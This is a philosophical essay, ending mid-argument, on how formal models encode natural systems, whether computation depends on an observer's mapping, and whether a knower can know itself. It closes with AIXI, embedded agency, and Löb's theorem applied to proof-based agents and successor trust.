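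Suppose the greenhouse is at 30 degrees, the air outside is at 10, and the engineer opens the vent. She encodes the temperature difference as the number 20. Her formal system has one rule, which halves the number every ten minutes. After twenty minutes the number is 5, which she decodes as "the thermometer will read 15". The thermometer actually reads 16. If the prediction decoded from $F$ matches what happens in $N$, the diagram *commutes* and $F$ is a model of $N$.

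She decides whether 15 and 16 count as the same place. *When Will a Modeling Relation Commute?* calls the acceptance or rejection of a model "a very subjective enterprise". Her choice of alphabet also affects whether the prediction is right. If the thermometer reported only "cold" (below 15), "mild" (15 to 24) or "hot" (25 and above), both numbers would be "mild" and the prediction would be exactly right.

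But the model won't work with just any alphabet she chooses. With these three words, no rule can determine what follows "hot", because air at 30 degrees cools to 20 in ten minutes, which is mild, while air at 44 degrees cools to 27, which is still hot.

The rule about halving does not mention a greenhouse and could also describe a drug leaving the blood. The choices to subtract 10 from the air's temperature and ignore its humidity do not come from the air either. *On Reverse Engineering* therefore holds that one cannot work out the encoding or the decoding from within either system. *Integral Biomathics* goes further, claiming that the encoding and decoding belong to neither the natural world nor the formal one, and calls this consistent with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. That comparison is loose, because Gödel's theorems do not concern how a theory's symbols connect to the physical world.

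The stronger claim is also ambiguous. The encoding is not part of the greenhouse air, but the engineer, her thermometer and her habit of subtracting 10 are part of nature. A colleague could model all three, but would have to use another encoding that the new model leaves out, as in Pattee's chain of measuring devices.

### One gate, two functions

The choice of encoding can change which mathematical function a device computes. Suppose the greenhouse has two thermometers, each connected to a wire that carries 5 volts (high) when the air is hot and 0 volts (low) when it is not. The wires lead to a gate, a simple electronic component whose output is high only when both inputs are high. A high output opens the vent.

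| Voltages: inputs → output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The middle column is the truth table of AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The right-hand column is the truth table of OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Both columns describe the same gate. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop and Nasuto take this example from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues and conclude that what a system computes always depends partly on an observer's mapping.

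The two columns describe the same behaviour in different ways. On the first reading, the gate opens the vent if both thermometers show that the air is hot. On the second, it keeps the vent shut if at least one of them does not. A gardener who knew either description would know when the vent will open.

Relabelling can produce only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two bits, even if we choose the meaning of high and low separately for each of the three wires. It cannot produce "exactly one input is 1", because that function gives 1 for two of the four input pairs, while the gate always gives one output for one pair and the opposite output for the other three.

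Some larger circuits compute the same function when 0 and 1 are swapped everywhere. A standard adding circuit takes three one-digit binary numbers and gives their sum as two digits. If the inputs are high, high and low, the outputs are high and low. With high as 1, this represents 1 + 1 + 0 = binary 10, or two. With low as 1, it represents 0 + 0 + 1 = binary 01, or one. Both sums are correct, and the other seven input combinations also give correct sums under either reading. Bishop and Nasuto grant that more complex systems allow fewer consistent readings, but maintain that the mapping still plays a part.

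### Can any object run any program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the freedom to choose a mapping is almost unlimited. On the usual definition, a physical system runs a program if there is a mapping $f$ from its physical states to the program's states such that whenever the system goes from state $p$ to state $p'$, the program goes from $f(p)$ to $f(p')$. This definition is Rosen's diagram with a machine as the natural system.

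Suppose a program alternates between two states, $A, B, A, B$. Over four minutes, a rock in the sun passes through the physical states $r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4$, which all differ slightly because its surroundings keep affecting it. If $f$ maps $r_1$ and $r_3$ to $A$, and $r_2$ and $r_4$ to $B$, then the rock has run the program. A suitable $f$ exists for any other sequence of four states, so the rock has also run every other program of that length.

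John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules matched the program. He concluded that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Bishop used Putnam's argument against the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness, because if rocks run every program, that view implies that rocks are conscious.

David Chalmers replied that a program is more than the sequence of states it happens to go through. Suppose a program switches between $A$ and $B$ when its input is 1 and stays where it is when its input is 0. Given the inputs 1, 1, 1, it went through $A, B, A, B$. Given 1, 0, 1, it would have gone through $A, B, B, A$ instead. The mapping for the rock covers only the four states that occurred. It gives no reason to think the rock would have done anything corresponding to $A, B, B, A$ if something had touched it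 differently.

Chalmers granted that some very simple objects could pass even this test. An object with a clock and a dial can run any program that takes no inputs, given a clever enough mapping. He therefore also required the separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, and those parts to affect one another as the program specifies. A rock is extremely unlikely to meet this requirement for a program such as a word processor.

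The gate passes Chalmers's test both as AND and as OR, because on either reading it would respond correctly to all four pairs of inputs, including any that never occur. So the gate example survives his reply, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than Putnam wanted. A causal structure has no built-in labels for its states, and several descriptions can fit it equally well. The structure still does not depend on an observer, since the gate would respond to one pair of inputs differently from the rest even if nobody had ever thought of AND or OR.

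### Connecting symbols to the world

The names of the states matter less if something other than a name connects the states to the world. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining what that connection could be. He compares ungrounded symbols to a Chinese dictionary used by someone who knows no Chinese, where each word is defined only by more Chinese words. The main candidates for the connection are sensing, action and evolved function.

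A thermometer makes the symbol "21" depend on the air's temperature. In 1980, Searle rejected this way of giving symbols meaning. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese notes by following rules for handling the characters. If the room were inside a robot with a camera, the camera's signals would reach the person as more symbols, which the person would understand no better. This is a good reason to doubt that the person would understand Chinese, but a weaker reason to deny that the symbols refer to anything, because they would now vary with what is in front of the robot, whether or not the person knew it.

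Action narrows the possible readings further. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that can either move pieces against a human opponent or set the colours of a strip of lamps in an art installation. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. The program's text does leave this open, but a description that includes its connections can distinguish the two cases, because the wires lead to a chessboard in one and to lamps in the other. Likewise, in the greenhouse, a high voltage goes with hot air and an open vent whether we call it 1 or 0.

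Sensing and action do not explain how a symbol can be wrong, so they leave open whether the thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is mistaken. In organisms, an evolved function might settle such cases. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski holds that a mechanism in an organism can be described as computational because of its role in survival, so no outside interpreter is needed.

*Agency and the physics of numbers* (Myers and Madjid, 2018) quotes a finding that a frog will starve among dead flies because it does not see them. Its visual system responds to small dark things that move. Frogs have this response only because it brought their ancestors food, so a frog that snaps at a moving plastic pellet has made an error. The mechanism's history thus provides a standard of error. It also separates functions from side effects, such as a heart's pumping from its thumping. Monga (2025),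 in *The Unmarked and the Marked*, says a purely syntactic model cannot make this distinction.

Bishop and Nasuto answer that natural selection favours mechanisms that do something useful, but does not determine a single computational description of them. A gate in a frog's brain could be described as AND or OR, and the frog would eat just as well. They are right, but this is again a point about names. A more serious problem is that the frog's signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The frog's history fits all three, because they usually occurred together in its ancestors' ponds. Evolved function therefore rules out most meanings but leaves more than one possible.

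### Lerchner's mapmaker

Bishop and Nasuto consider it crucial that the engineer gave the robot's thermometer its function, whereas nobody gave the frog's visual system its function. A living cell continually makes its own parts, and hunger matters to an animal because its survival is at stake. The animal's distinction between food and everything else therefore comes from its own needs. *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020) similarly extends Rosen's diagram to other species, each of which has its own way of modelling the world.

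Bishop and Nasuto cite, as evidence that needs of this kind are indispensable, a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by living rat neurons in a dish. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. This suggests that living tissue is not sufficient for meaning, but it is poor evidence that a whole organism is necessary, because the dish also lacked most of the structure of a rat's brain.

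Lerchner (2026) argues more generally in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that no physical process is a computation until a "mapmaker", an active agent with experiences, has divided continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states.

Lerchner's argument depends on distinguishing two steps. In *discretisation*, a physical system settles into one of several stable conditions, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. In *alphabetisation*, a mapmaker assigns those conditions to symbols from a finite set. Lerchner maintains that physics can do only the first. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is real but doesn't affect the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol. The same sequence of voltages could stand for a melody, that melody played backwards, or a series of stock prices, depending on the mapping.

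Many theorists of mind explain consciousness by moving from physics to computation to consciousness, but Lerchner moves from physics to consciousness, then to concepts, and only then to computation. He argues that if computation needs a conscious mapmaker, it cannot produce one. In his view, sensors and motors do not change this, although he grants that they solve the part of Harnad's problem that concerns reference.

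In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) reply that the argument wrongly treats labeling a system's states and dividing the system into states as the same kind of choice. They agree that the label "melody" or "stock price" depends on an observer. Changing such a label alters no prediction about what the system will do, so the label cannot be wrong about the system. But a division into states affects those predictions and can make them wrong, as the engineer's three words did for how the greenhouse cools. One can test a division by intervening in the system and checking whether the effects match those predicted from the division.

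They would also explain the two voltages differently. If the next transistor responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the circuit itself makes them equivalent. Ma and Kanai take this point from Gualtiero Piccinini, who identifies the digits in a computer by how its mechanism processes them. The mapmaker then only has to name the groups of equivalent voltages. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley rejects Piccinini's account but agrees that an account of computation without representation would be useful.

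Bishop and Nasuto object that a constrained mapping is still a mapping. Ma and Kanai concede that a theorist must choose where the system ends, which variables to use and which interventions to consider, and that different criteria may then favour different levels of detail. So Ma and Kanai have shown that the division into states is not arbitrary, but they have not shown that only one division is possible.

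This is still enough to block Lerchner's reversal. Someone has to write a description of a coastline and choose how much detail to include, but the coast exists before the description. To show that computation presupposes a mapmaker, Lerchner would have to show that the causal organisation itself depends on one, not just that its description does. Ma and Kanai do not claim that such organisation is enough for consciousness, only that the argument from labels does not rule this out. Another reply, *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026), accepts Lerchner's argument in full and adds conditions that a mapmaker must meet.

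### Could a mechanism be the mapmaker?

Suppose the engineer gives the robot a program that chooses its own alphabet. The program records how far the greenhouse is above the outside temperature, tries many ways of dividing the range, and tests how well each symbol predicts the next. It would soon reject the division into cold, mild and hot, and might settle on boundaries at 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees. Since the difference halves every ten minutes, a difference of 20 to 40 degrees falls to between 10 and 20 in that time, and one of 10 to 20 falls to between 5 and 10. In this range, each symbol is always followed by the next one down.

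The engineer supplied the standard by which the program chose an alphabet, divided the temperature range, encoded the readings, and evaluated the result. Prediction alone would not have been enough, because using the same symbol for every temperature makes prediction perfect but conveys nothing about the temperature. She had to make the program favor symbols that are both predictable and informative, and she had to choose temperature as the quantity to encode.

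She learned some of her own standards from other people, and some of what she finds important, such as warmth and food, goes back to natural selection. Natural selection doesn't decide anything, so if we trace the question of who decides far enough back, we may reach a process in which nobody does.

Lerchner accepts something like this for organisms. He writes that an organism does not choose its divisions by an algorithm, and that its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states. He therefore has to explain why a metabolism can do this and a sensor with a learning program cannot. He argues that a concept such as "red" requires the experience of red. Without that experience, he says, a program that groups similar data has found only a dense region in a space of numbers. The theorists he is arguing against would reject that premise. If a mechanism can group states without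 experience, it needs no earlier mapmaker, and there is no circularity.

Myers and Madjid give a different reason to think that modelling takes more than computation. They cite their own quantum theory theorem that infinitely many inequivalent explanations exactly fit any given set of probabilities. Evidence and logic therefore never single out one explanation, so someone has to guess. They model the guesser as a kind of computer that Turing described in 1936, which sometimes stops and waits for an outside operator to make an arbitrary choice.

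The theorem supports the need for a choice, but the choice could follow a rule, such as a program always picking the explanation with the shortest description, as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. The evidence would not determine that rule or the language used to measure the descriptions, but it would not determine a person's guess either. Myers and Madjid themselves allow a symbol-handling agent to be an organism or a machine.

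A mapmaker has to be non-symbolic in one sense, because encoding, like Pattee's measuring, has to be carried out and not just described. Even an agent with a *bridge hypothesis*, which links its input symbols to physical events in its model of the world, needs a sensor to produce those symbols. But meeting this requirement doesn't take experiences, since a thermometer meets it and has none.

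## Can the knower become an object of its own knowledge?

Lerchner's mapmaker divides the world into states that symbols can stand for, and it might try to divide itself the same way. Indian philosophers argued long ago that this must fail, because a knower can never be an object of its own knowledge.

*The Bṛhadāraṇyaka Upaniṣad* (trans. Mādhavānanda, 1950), a Sanskrit scripture from the first millennium BCE, contains one of the oldest statements of this problem. Ushasta asks the sage Yajnavalkya to explain the self that is within everything. Yajnavalkya replies that it is whatever breathes when Ushasta breathes. Ushasta complains that this is like listing the features of a cow when someone has asked to see one. Yajnavalkya answers that "you cannot know that which is the knower of knowledge".

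The philosopher Sankara, who wrote a commentary on the text around the eighth century CE, explains this answer by distinguishing two kinds of vision. Ordinary vision is an act of the mind working through the eye. It begins and ends, and reveals only colour and form. The vision of the self, which Sankara calls the witness, has no beginning or end and is present in every ordinary act of seeing. Ordinary vision cannot reveal the witness, because the witness has no colour or form.

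Elsewhere in the *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad*, Yajnavalkya asks his wife, Maitreyi, through what one should know the knower. Sankara comments that any instrument of knowledge is itself an object, which the knower uses to learn about other objects. He adds, "As fire does not burn itself, so the self does not know itself."

### Two arguments

These passages suggest two arguments that are easy to confuse. The *regress argument* is about a series of acts:

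1. A knower can know one of its acts of knowing only through another, later act.
2. At any moment, one of the knower's acts is the latest.
3. So at any moment, there is an act that the knower does not yet know.
4. If there is always such an act, then something in the knower must stay unknown to it forever.
5. So something in the knower must stay unknown to it forever.

For example, the engineer reads the greenhouse thermometer at nine o'clock. A minute later she notices that she has read it, and a minute after that she notices that she noticed. Whenever she stops, she has not noticed her last act.

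The *action argument* doesn't involve a series:

1. To know something is to act on it.
2. Nothing can act on itself.
3. So a knower cannot know itself.

Sankara's example is fire, which cannot burn itself, and the Buddhist philosopher Shantideva's is a sword, which cannot cut itself. If the argument is sound, the engineer cannot know herself even a minute later.

The second premise is true of the edge of a blade, but not of everything. A person can wash herself because one hand can wash the other. A glass thermometer always measures itself, since it shows the temperature of the liquid inside it, and it shows the temperature of the air only because the two have become equal. The action argument must therefore also assume that the knower is too simple to act on itself in such ways. Sankara accepts this assumption, since he takes the self to be uniform and unchanging, but a brain or a robot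 has many parts that can act on one another.

### Kant's "I" and Wittgenstein's eye

Philosophers of Immanuel Kant's time claimed to prove that the soul is a lasting substance. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant called their arguments paralogisms, meaning arguments that fail because of their form. In his reconstruction, they reasoned that anything we can think of only as a subject is a substance, that a thinking being can think of itself only as a subject, and that it is therefore a substance. Kant replied that the premises use "think of as a subject" in different senses, since the first concerns an object that someone might come across and the second concerns only the role of the word "I" in every thought. Similarly, the engineer may begin every line of her notebook with "I", but this does not prove that one lasting thing wrote them all.

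Memory doesn't prove it either. Kant compares minds to elastic balls that pass on their motion when they collide. Suppose one substance passed all its states, along with its awareness of them, to a second, which passed them to a third. The third would remember the whole history as its own, although it had been there only for the end. A robot whose log moves to a new computer every night would be in a similar position.

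Kant thought we cannot examine this "I" on its own, because any judgement about it already uses it. His argument resembles Yajnavalkya's, but his conclusion is narrower. He allows that people can observe their own thoughts and feelings as these appear to them, and denies only that they can learn in this way what the thinker is in itself.

In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein puts the knower outside the world. He imagines writing a book called *The World as I Found It*, in which he would describe his body and say which parts obey his will, but could not mention the subject who found the world. He compares the subject to an eye, which is not in its own visual field, and adds that nothing in the visual field lets us infer that an eye sees it.

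The greenhouse camera doesn't appear in its own photographs either. But parallel shelves converge in those photographs, and the engineer can use this to work out where the camera stood. To do so, she needs to know how cameras form images, which she couldn't learn from a single photograph, so Wittgenstein may be right about one image on its own. But a knower isn't limited to one image and can also look in a mirror. Wittgenstein could answer that a mirror shows a physical eye, whereas his subject is not a thing in the world. But then comparing the subject to an eye gives his claim little support, since an eye is missing from its own view only because it is a physical thing in a particular place.

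### Can an act be aware of itself?

The Buddhist philosopher Dignaga (fifth to sixth century) rejected the first premise of the regress argument. He held that a cognition has two appearances, that of its object and that of itself (Mascarello 2025, *Self-Awareness in Tibetan Buddhism*). Someone who sees a jar is aware of both the jar and seeing it, without needing a second act of awareness.

A person who sees a jar can later remember seeing it, as well as the jar itself. Dignaga argued that people can remember only what they have experienced, so she must have experienced her seeing at the time. If she had experienced it through a second act, she could remember that act too, and would have needed a third act to experience it, and so on without end. He concluded that her seeing was aware of itself.

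The argument from memory has several weak points. Mascarello reports Birgit Kellner's objection that it covers only cognitions that people can remember, and it is not clear that Dignaga thought they could remember all of them. The regress also stops at the first act that nobody could remember, since that act would not require a further one. *On the Argument of Infinite Regress in Proving Self-awareness* (2018) names Kumarila Bhatta and Bhatta Jayanta among the argument's historical Indian critics. The person may also remember only the jar and infer that she must have seen it. *Recall the memory argument for inner awareness* develops the tenth-century philosopher Utpaladeva's objection to the idea that anyone can recall the subjective character of a past experience as such. These objections weaken the argument, but they do not show that cognitions lack awareness of themselves.

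Dharmakirti, who continued Dignaga's work, gave a different regress argument. He argued that we perceive an object only if our perception of it exists, and that a perception we do not know about cannot function as one. If we knew each perception only through another, we would have to complete an endless series of perceptions before we perceived anything. As Kellner notes, he moves from claiming that the perception must *exist* to claiming that we must *know* about it. The robot's thermometer has to work for the robot to register "21", but the robot does not have to know that it works.

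Dignaga can also answer the action argument, because he denies its first premise. In a passage that Mascarello quotes, he says that nothing really performs an activity, although a cognition seems to. So when a cognition is aware of itself, it isn't doing anything to itself.

Buddhists who shared this view compared an idea to a lamp, which needs no second lamp to make it visible. Sankara, in *Vedanta Sutras*, says this is as absurd as saying that fire burns itself. He argues that a thousand lamps inside a solid mass of rock reveal nothing because no one is there to see them, and that an idea likewise needs a witness. His opponents ask whether the witness also needs a witness. Sankara says it does not, because the existence of the witnessing self is "self-proved". They object that he has only restated their own view, and he answers that ideas are many and pass away, while the self is one and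 permanent.

That difference doesn't help Sankara, because lasting forever doesn't make something any more able to be the object of its own act. He must therefore mean that the witness can be evident without being the object of any act, and he needs to explain why a brief idea could not be evident in the same way.

The European phenomenologists Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, who studied experience from the standpoint of the person who has it, reached a position close to Dignaga's and also denied the first premise of both arguments. They held that people have a *pre-reflective* self-consciousness, an awareness of their own experience that comes before any reflection on it and does not turn it into an object. In Sartre's example from *Being and Nothingness* (1943), a man is counting his cigarettes and thinking only about the cigarettes. When asked what he is doing, he answers at once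 that he is counting. Sartre takes this to show that the man was aware of his counting all along.

The man may answer quickly only because he has ready access to what he set out to do. A robot that keeps its current task in memory can say "counting" just as quickly, and few people would conclude that each step of its count was aware of itself. Some cases suggest that pre-reflective awareness can be absent, such as the driver who arrives home and remembers nothing of the road. A phenomenologist can reply that the driver was aware of seeing the road but did not store the experience. That is possible, but then people's reports are a poor guide to whether they had pre-reflective awareness.

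If knowing an act only means having a record of it, the first premise of the regress argument is false even for a machine. The robot's log could contain the line "Entry 5: entry 5 records a reading of 21." Writing that line is a single act, and the line describes both itself and the air. So a system can record that it is recording without a second act, but that record is far from complete. The line omits, for example, how long its last character took to write.

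### Always one comment behind

Gilbert Ryle accepted the regress but denied that it leads to anything mysterious. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he discusses what he calls higher-order acts, such as commenting on a comment or laughing at oneself. A critic who reviews a book is not also reviewing his own review, but he can do that the following week. Comments on oneself are therefore always one step behind, which Ryle calls "eternal penultimacy", but each comment can include whatever the previous one left out.

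Ryle thus rejects the fourth premise of the regress argument. There is always a latest act, but it is not always the same one. The engineer's act of reading the thermometer at nine o'clock is unknown to her only until she notices it.

Ryle also explains why the self seems so elusive. Someone who tries to catch herself thinking finds only the thought she had a moment ago, and may conclude that a hidden thinker has slipped away. In Ryle's words, "His quarry was the hunter." On this view, the action argument's second premise is false of people, since one of a person's acts can be about another.

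Ryle is wrong to say that a comment can never be about itself, since "This comment is in English" is about itself and is true. This mistake doesn't weaken his case, because if a comment can be about itself, even the latest act may not be entirely out of reach.

Sankara would answer that Ryle has discussed only acts, while the witness is what is aware of all of them. Ryle would reply that there is no witness beyond the person, who learns about herself in much the same way as she learns about other people, by noticing what she does and says. This is plausible for vanity or laziness, which our friends often notice before we do, but not for a headache, which nobody discovers by listening to her own complaints. Ryle gives a good reason not to believe in a permanently hidden knower, but his account of how people know what they are feeling now is much weaker.

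### Observers as subjects and as objects

Realpe (2024), in *How can scientists establish an observer-independent science?*, restates the problem in physical terms. Suppose you watch a scientist, Fabienne, doing an experiment. Call what you are watching $S$, and call the physical processes in you that go with your experience of it $\{S\}$. You are not observing $\{S\}$. If you tried to observe it together with $S$, you would be making a new observation, and the processes that went with that one would be

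$$\{S+\{S\}\}.$$

So the processes that let you make your present observation are never part of what you observe. Realpe calls Fabienne an *observer-as-object* here, and you an *observer-as-subject*. These are roles rather than kinds of being, so Fabienne could study you, and the processes in your brain would then be objects for her.

Realpe compares observers to mirrors and video cameras. A camera connected to a screen can film the screen, but it cannot film itself. If two such systems face each other, each can film the other and so show an indirect image of itself. He stresses that there is nothing mystical in this.

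He then suggests, more boldly, modelling the processes behind your own observation as random fluctuations with no lower-level mechanism, because you cannot observe them yourself. He hopes to recover features of quantum mechanics this way. He presents this as a conjecture, and it does not follow from the regress, because Fabienne could explain the same processes mechanically and tell you what she found, and you could put her explanation into your own model.

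The regress also doesn't prevent you from observing your own brain correctly. Imagine a scanner sorts your brain activity into one of ten patterns and shows you the current one on a screen. Looking at the screen changes the activity, but the display may still settle on a fixed point, like the robot's forecast of 0.6, and be accurate while you look at it. The display would still be a summary, since each pattern covers a great many brain states.

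Rickles, in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, defends a broader limit, arguing that people can never step back far enough to see everything. "Jootsing" is Douglas Hofstadter's word for jumping out of the system, as people do when they step back from the rules of a game and change them. Rickles reasons that knowing something means setting it apart as an object, so "we cannot observe a totality of which we are a part". He applies this limit even to God.

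The argument depends almost entirely on this premise, which Dignaga and the phenomenologists would reject. Breuer's theorem is also weaker than Rickles's claim, because it allows an observer to infer, on a particular occasion, the present state of a whole that includes him. Rickles could reply that inference isn't observation, but he intends his limit to cover knowledge as well.

All these arguments concern accessible capture, because they are about what an observer can find out about itself. They don't show that any part of the observer is missing from its physical state, or that it would forecast the weather any worse. They also don't require the observer to be conscious. If the robot only writes entries about earlier entries, it always has a latest entry that it hasn't yet commented on, but an engineer can read that entry at any time.

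### What Mary learns

The cable might not give the engineer everything about a conscious observer, however. The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known argument for this in 1982. He imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and screens, she has learned everything that physics and biology can tell her about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The *knowledge argument* runs as follows:

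1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

Mary's books are a long string of symbols. If the argument succeeds, no string that states only physical facts can capture an observation experientially, however complete it is in other ways.

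Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis reject the third premise. They say that Mary gains the ability to recognise, imagine and remember red, but doesn't learn a new fact. Similarly, people don't learn to ride a bicycle from a book, but we don't conclude from this that cycling involves non-physical facts.

One difficulty is that knowing what an experience is like seems possible without these abilities. Someone looking at a particular shade of red knows what it is like, but a minute later she may be unable to pick it out from very similar shades or imagine it exactly. Having the ability to imagine an experience may also not be enough for knowing what it is like. In an example from Earl Conee, Martha is excellent at imagining shades that lie between two others. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between two reds she knows. She is now able to imagine cherry red,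 but until she does, she doesn't seem to know what it is like.

Brian Loar and others accept that Mary gains knowledge but deny that she learns a new fact. On their view, she gains a new concept for a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* may later learn that Samuel Clemens wrote it, which is the same fact under another name.

Defenders of Jackson reply that this person also learns that one man had both names. They suspect that Mary must likewise learn something further about the brain state she had read about, namely how it feels. Some philosophers on Loar's side answer that her new concept works like quotation marks. Quotation marks refer to a word by enclosing the word itself, and Mary's concept refers to the experience of red by using an instance of it, so no additional property has to connect the concept to the experience. This would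 also explain why her books could not give her the concept, since they describe the experience but contain no instances of it. This reply is better than the one about abilities because it lets Mary learn something, though critics can still ask why a brain state should feel like anything to the person who is in it.

Jackson later gave up the argument, but neither reply implies that reading the books gave Mary what seeing the tomato gave her. If either reply is right, a string that fully describes someone's brain may *determine* what her experience is like without *conveying* it to a reader who has never seen red. If Jackson's original conclusion is right, a purely physical description does not even determine what the experience is like.

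Daniel Dennett imagines a robot, RoboMary, that gets round Mary's problem. It has black-and-white cameras and a complete description of how robots of its model respond to colour. It uses the description to work out what state a red tomato would put it in, then puts itself in that state. If such robots have experiences, RoboMary finds out what red is like without ever seeing it. People cannot put their brains into a state just by reading a description of it, so part of Mary's problem may be a human limitation. But until RoboMary entered the state, it was no better off than Mary, despite having the complete description. If such robots have no experiences, entering the state only gives RoboMary a new way to sort tomatoes, and the knowledge argument does not apply because there is no experience for the description to convey.

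## How can a formal agent reason about itself?

RoboMary could reason from a complete description of robots like itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, cannot do the same, because none of the worlds it considers contains an AIXI.

At each step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. At step $k$ it chooses the action that maximises its expected total reward up to some final step $m$:

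$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_1\dots e_m\,\|\,a_1\dots a_m).$$

The rule takes a maximum wherever AIXI has a choice and a weighted sum wherever the environment responds. The weights come from a version of algorithmic probability in which the programs also read the agent's actions:

$$\xi(e_1\dots e_m\,\|\,a_1\dots a_m)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

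Each program $p$ is a hypothesis about the environment, and shorter programs get more weight. Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and only one step remains. Under the first program, opening the vent earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns nothing. Under the second, the rewards are reversed. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so opening the vent has an expected reward of 0.8 and AIXI opens it.

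To calculate these weights exactly, AIXI would have to determine which programs ever print the percepts it has received, which no program can do in general because of the halting problem. Every environment in the sum is a program, but AIXI is not, so its hypotheses include neither a world with a second AIXI in it nor a world whose laws produce AIXI's own actions.

AIXI may still predict such a world fairly well. Its total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any program in the sum by at most roughly that program's length. But good predictions of what has happened do not guarantee good actions, and the main proofs that agents like AIXI act well assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

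### Putting the agent inside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison between AIXI and someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but does not believe that the game is running their mind. Similarly, AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses actions.

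*Embedded Agency* describes what changes when an agent is part of its world. The agent no longer has a known function from actions to results, because its choice is itself an event in the world. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as a physical thing with parts.

One simple repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version *joint AIXI*. It applies algorithmic probability to the whole history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, so its hypotheses are programs that print both actions and percepts.

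Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very easy environment, one that returns each action as the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percepts so far falls to zero, whereas for AIXI that probability never drops below a fixed positive number. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether rescaling also works for random environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequence of actions that makes it fail, which no program could generate.

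### Löb's theorem

A proof-based agent takes as input the text of a program that describes its world, including the agent's own program. It searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions, then outputs an action. By the recursion theorem, its program can use its own text, so the agent can represent itself exactly, as a program.

Suppose the agent's proofs are in a theory $T$ that includes arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". One might expect $T$ to prove $\Box P\to P$ for every sentence $P$, since this says only that $T$'s proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem states that

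$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box P\to P,\text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

So $T$ can vouch for its proofs of $P$ only if it proves $P$ anyway. The argument has four steps:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence $S$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box S\to P$. In words, $S$ is "If $T$ proves this sentence, then $P$."
2. If $T$ proves $S$, then $T$ also proves that it proves $S$, and from the two it proves $P$. This reasoning is simple enough for $T$ to carry out, so $T$ proves $\Box S\to\Box P$.
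3. We assumed that $T$ proves $\Box P\to P$. Therefore $T$ proves $\Box S\to P$, which is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ proves $S$.
4. $T$ then also proves $\Box S$, and from $\Box S\to P$ it proves $P$.

The theorem can lead an agent that knows its own program to make an absurd choice. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about money. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 yields $x$ dollars and taking the 10 yields $y$, with $x>y$. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

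Let $P$ be the sentence "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing." Suppose $T$ proves $P$. An agent that searches long enough will find the proof and take the 5. The first half of $P$ is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. So if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true, and $T$ can prove this implication from the agent's program. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $P$, and the agent takes the 5.

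The agent makes no logical error, but it mistakenly treats "if I take the 10, I get nothing" as a reason against taking the 10, when the sentence is true only because the agent won't take the 10. Having the agent occasionally act at random would prevent it from proving what it will do, but an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken on purpose.

### Trusting a successor

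In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem also makes it hard for a proof-based agent to approve a successor. Suppose the greenhouse robot takes an action only if $T$ proves the action is safe for the plants. It is considering a faster program that would use $T$ to follow the same rule. Installing the program is an action, so the robot first has to prove that everything the new program does will be safe.

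The robot can prove that the new program will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves "$b$ is safe". To conclude that $b$ is safe, it needs

$$\Box(b\text{ is safe})\to b\text{ is safe}.$$

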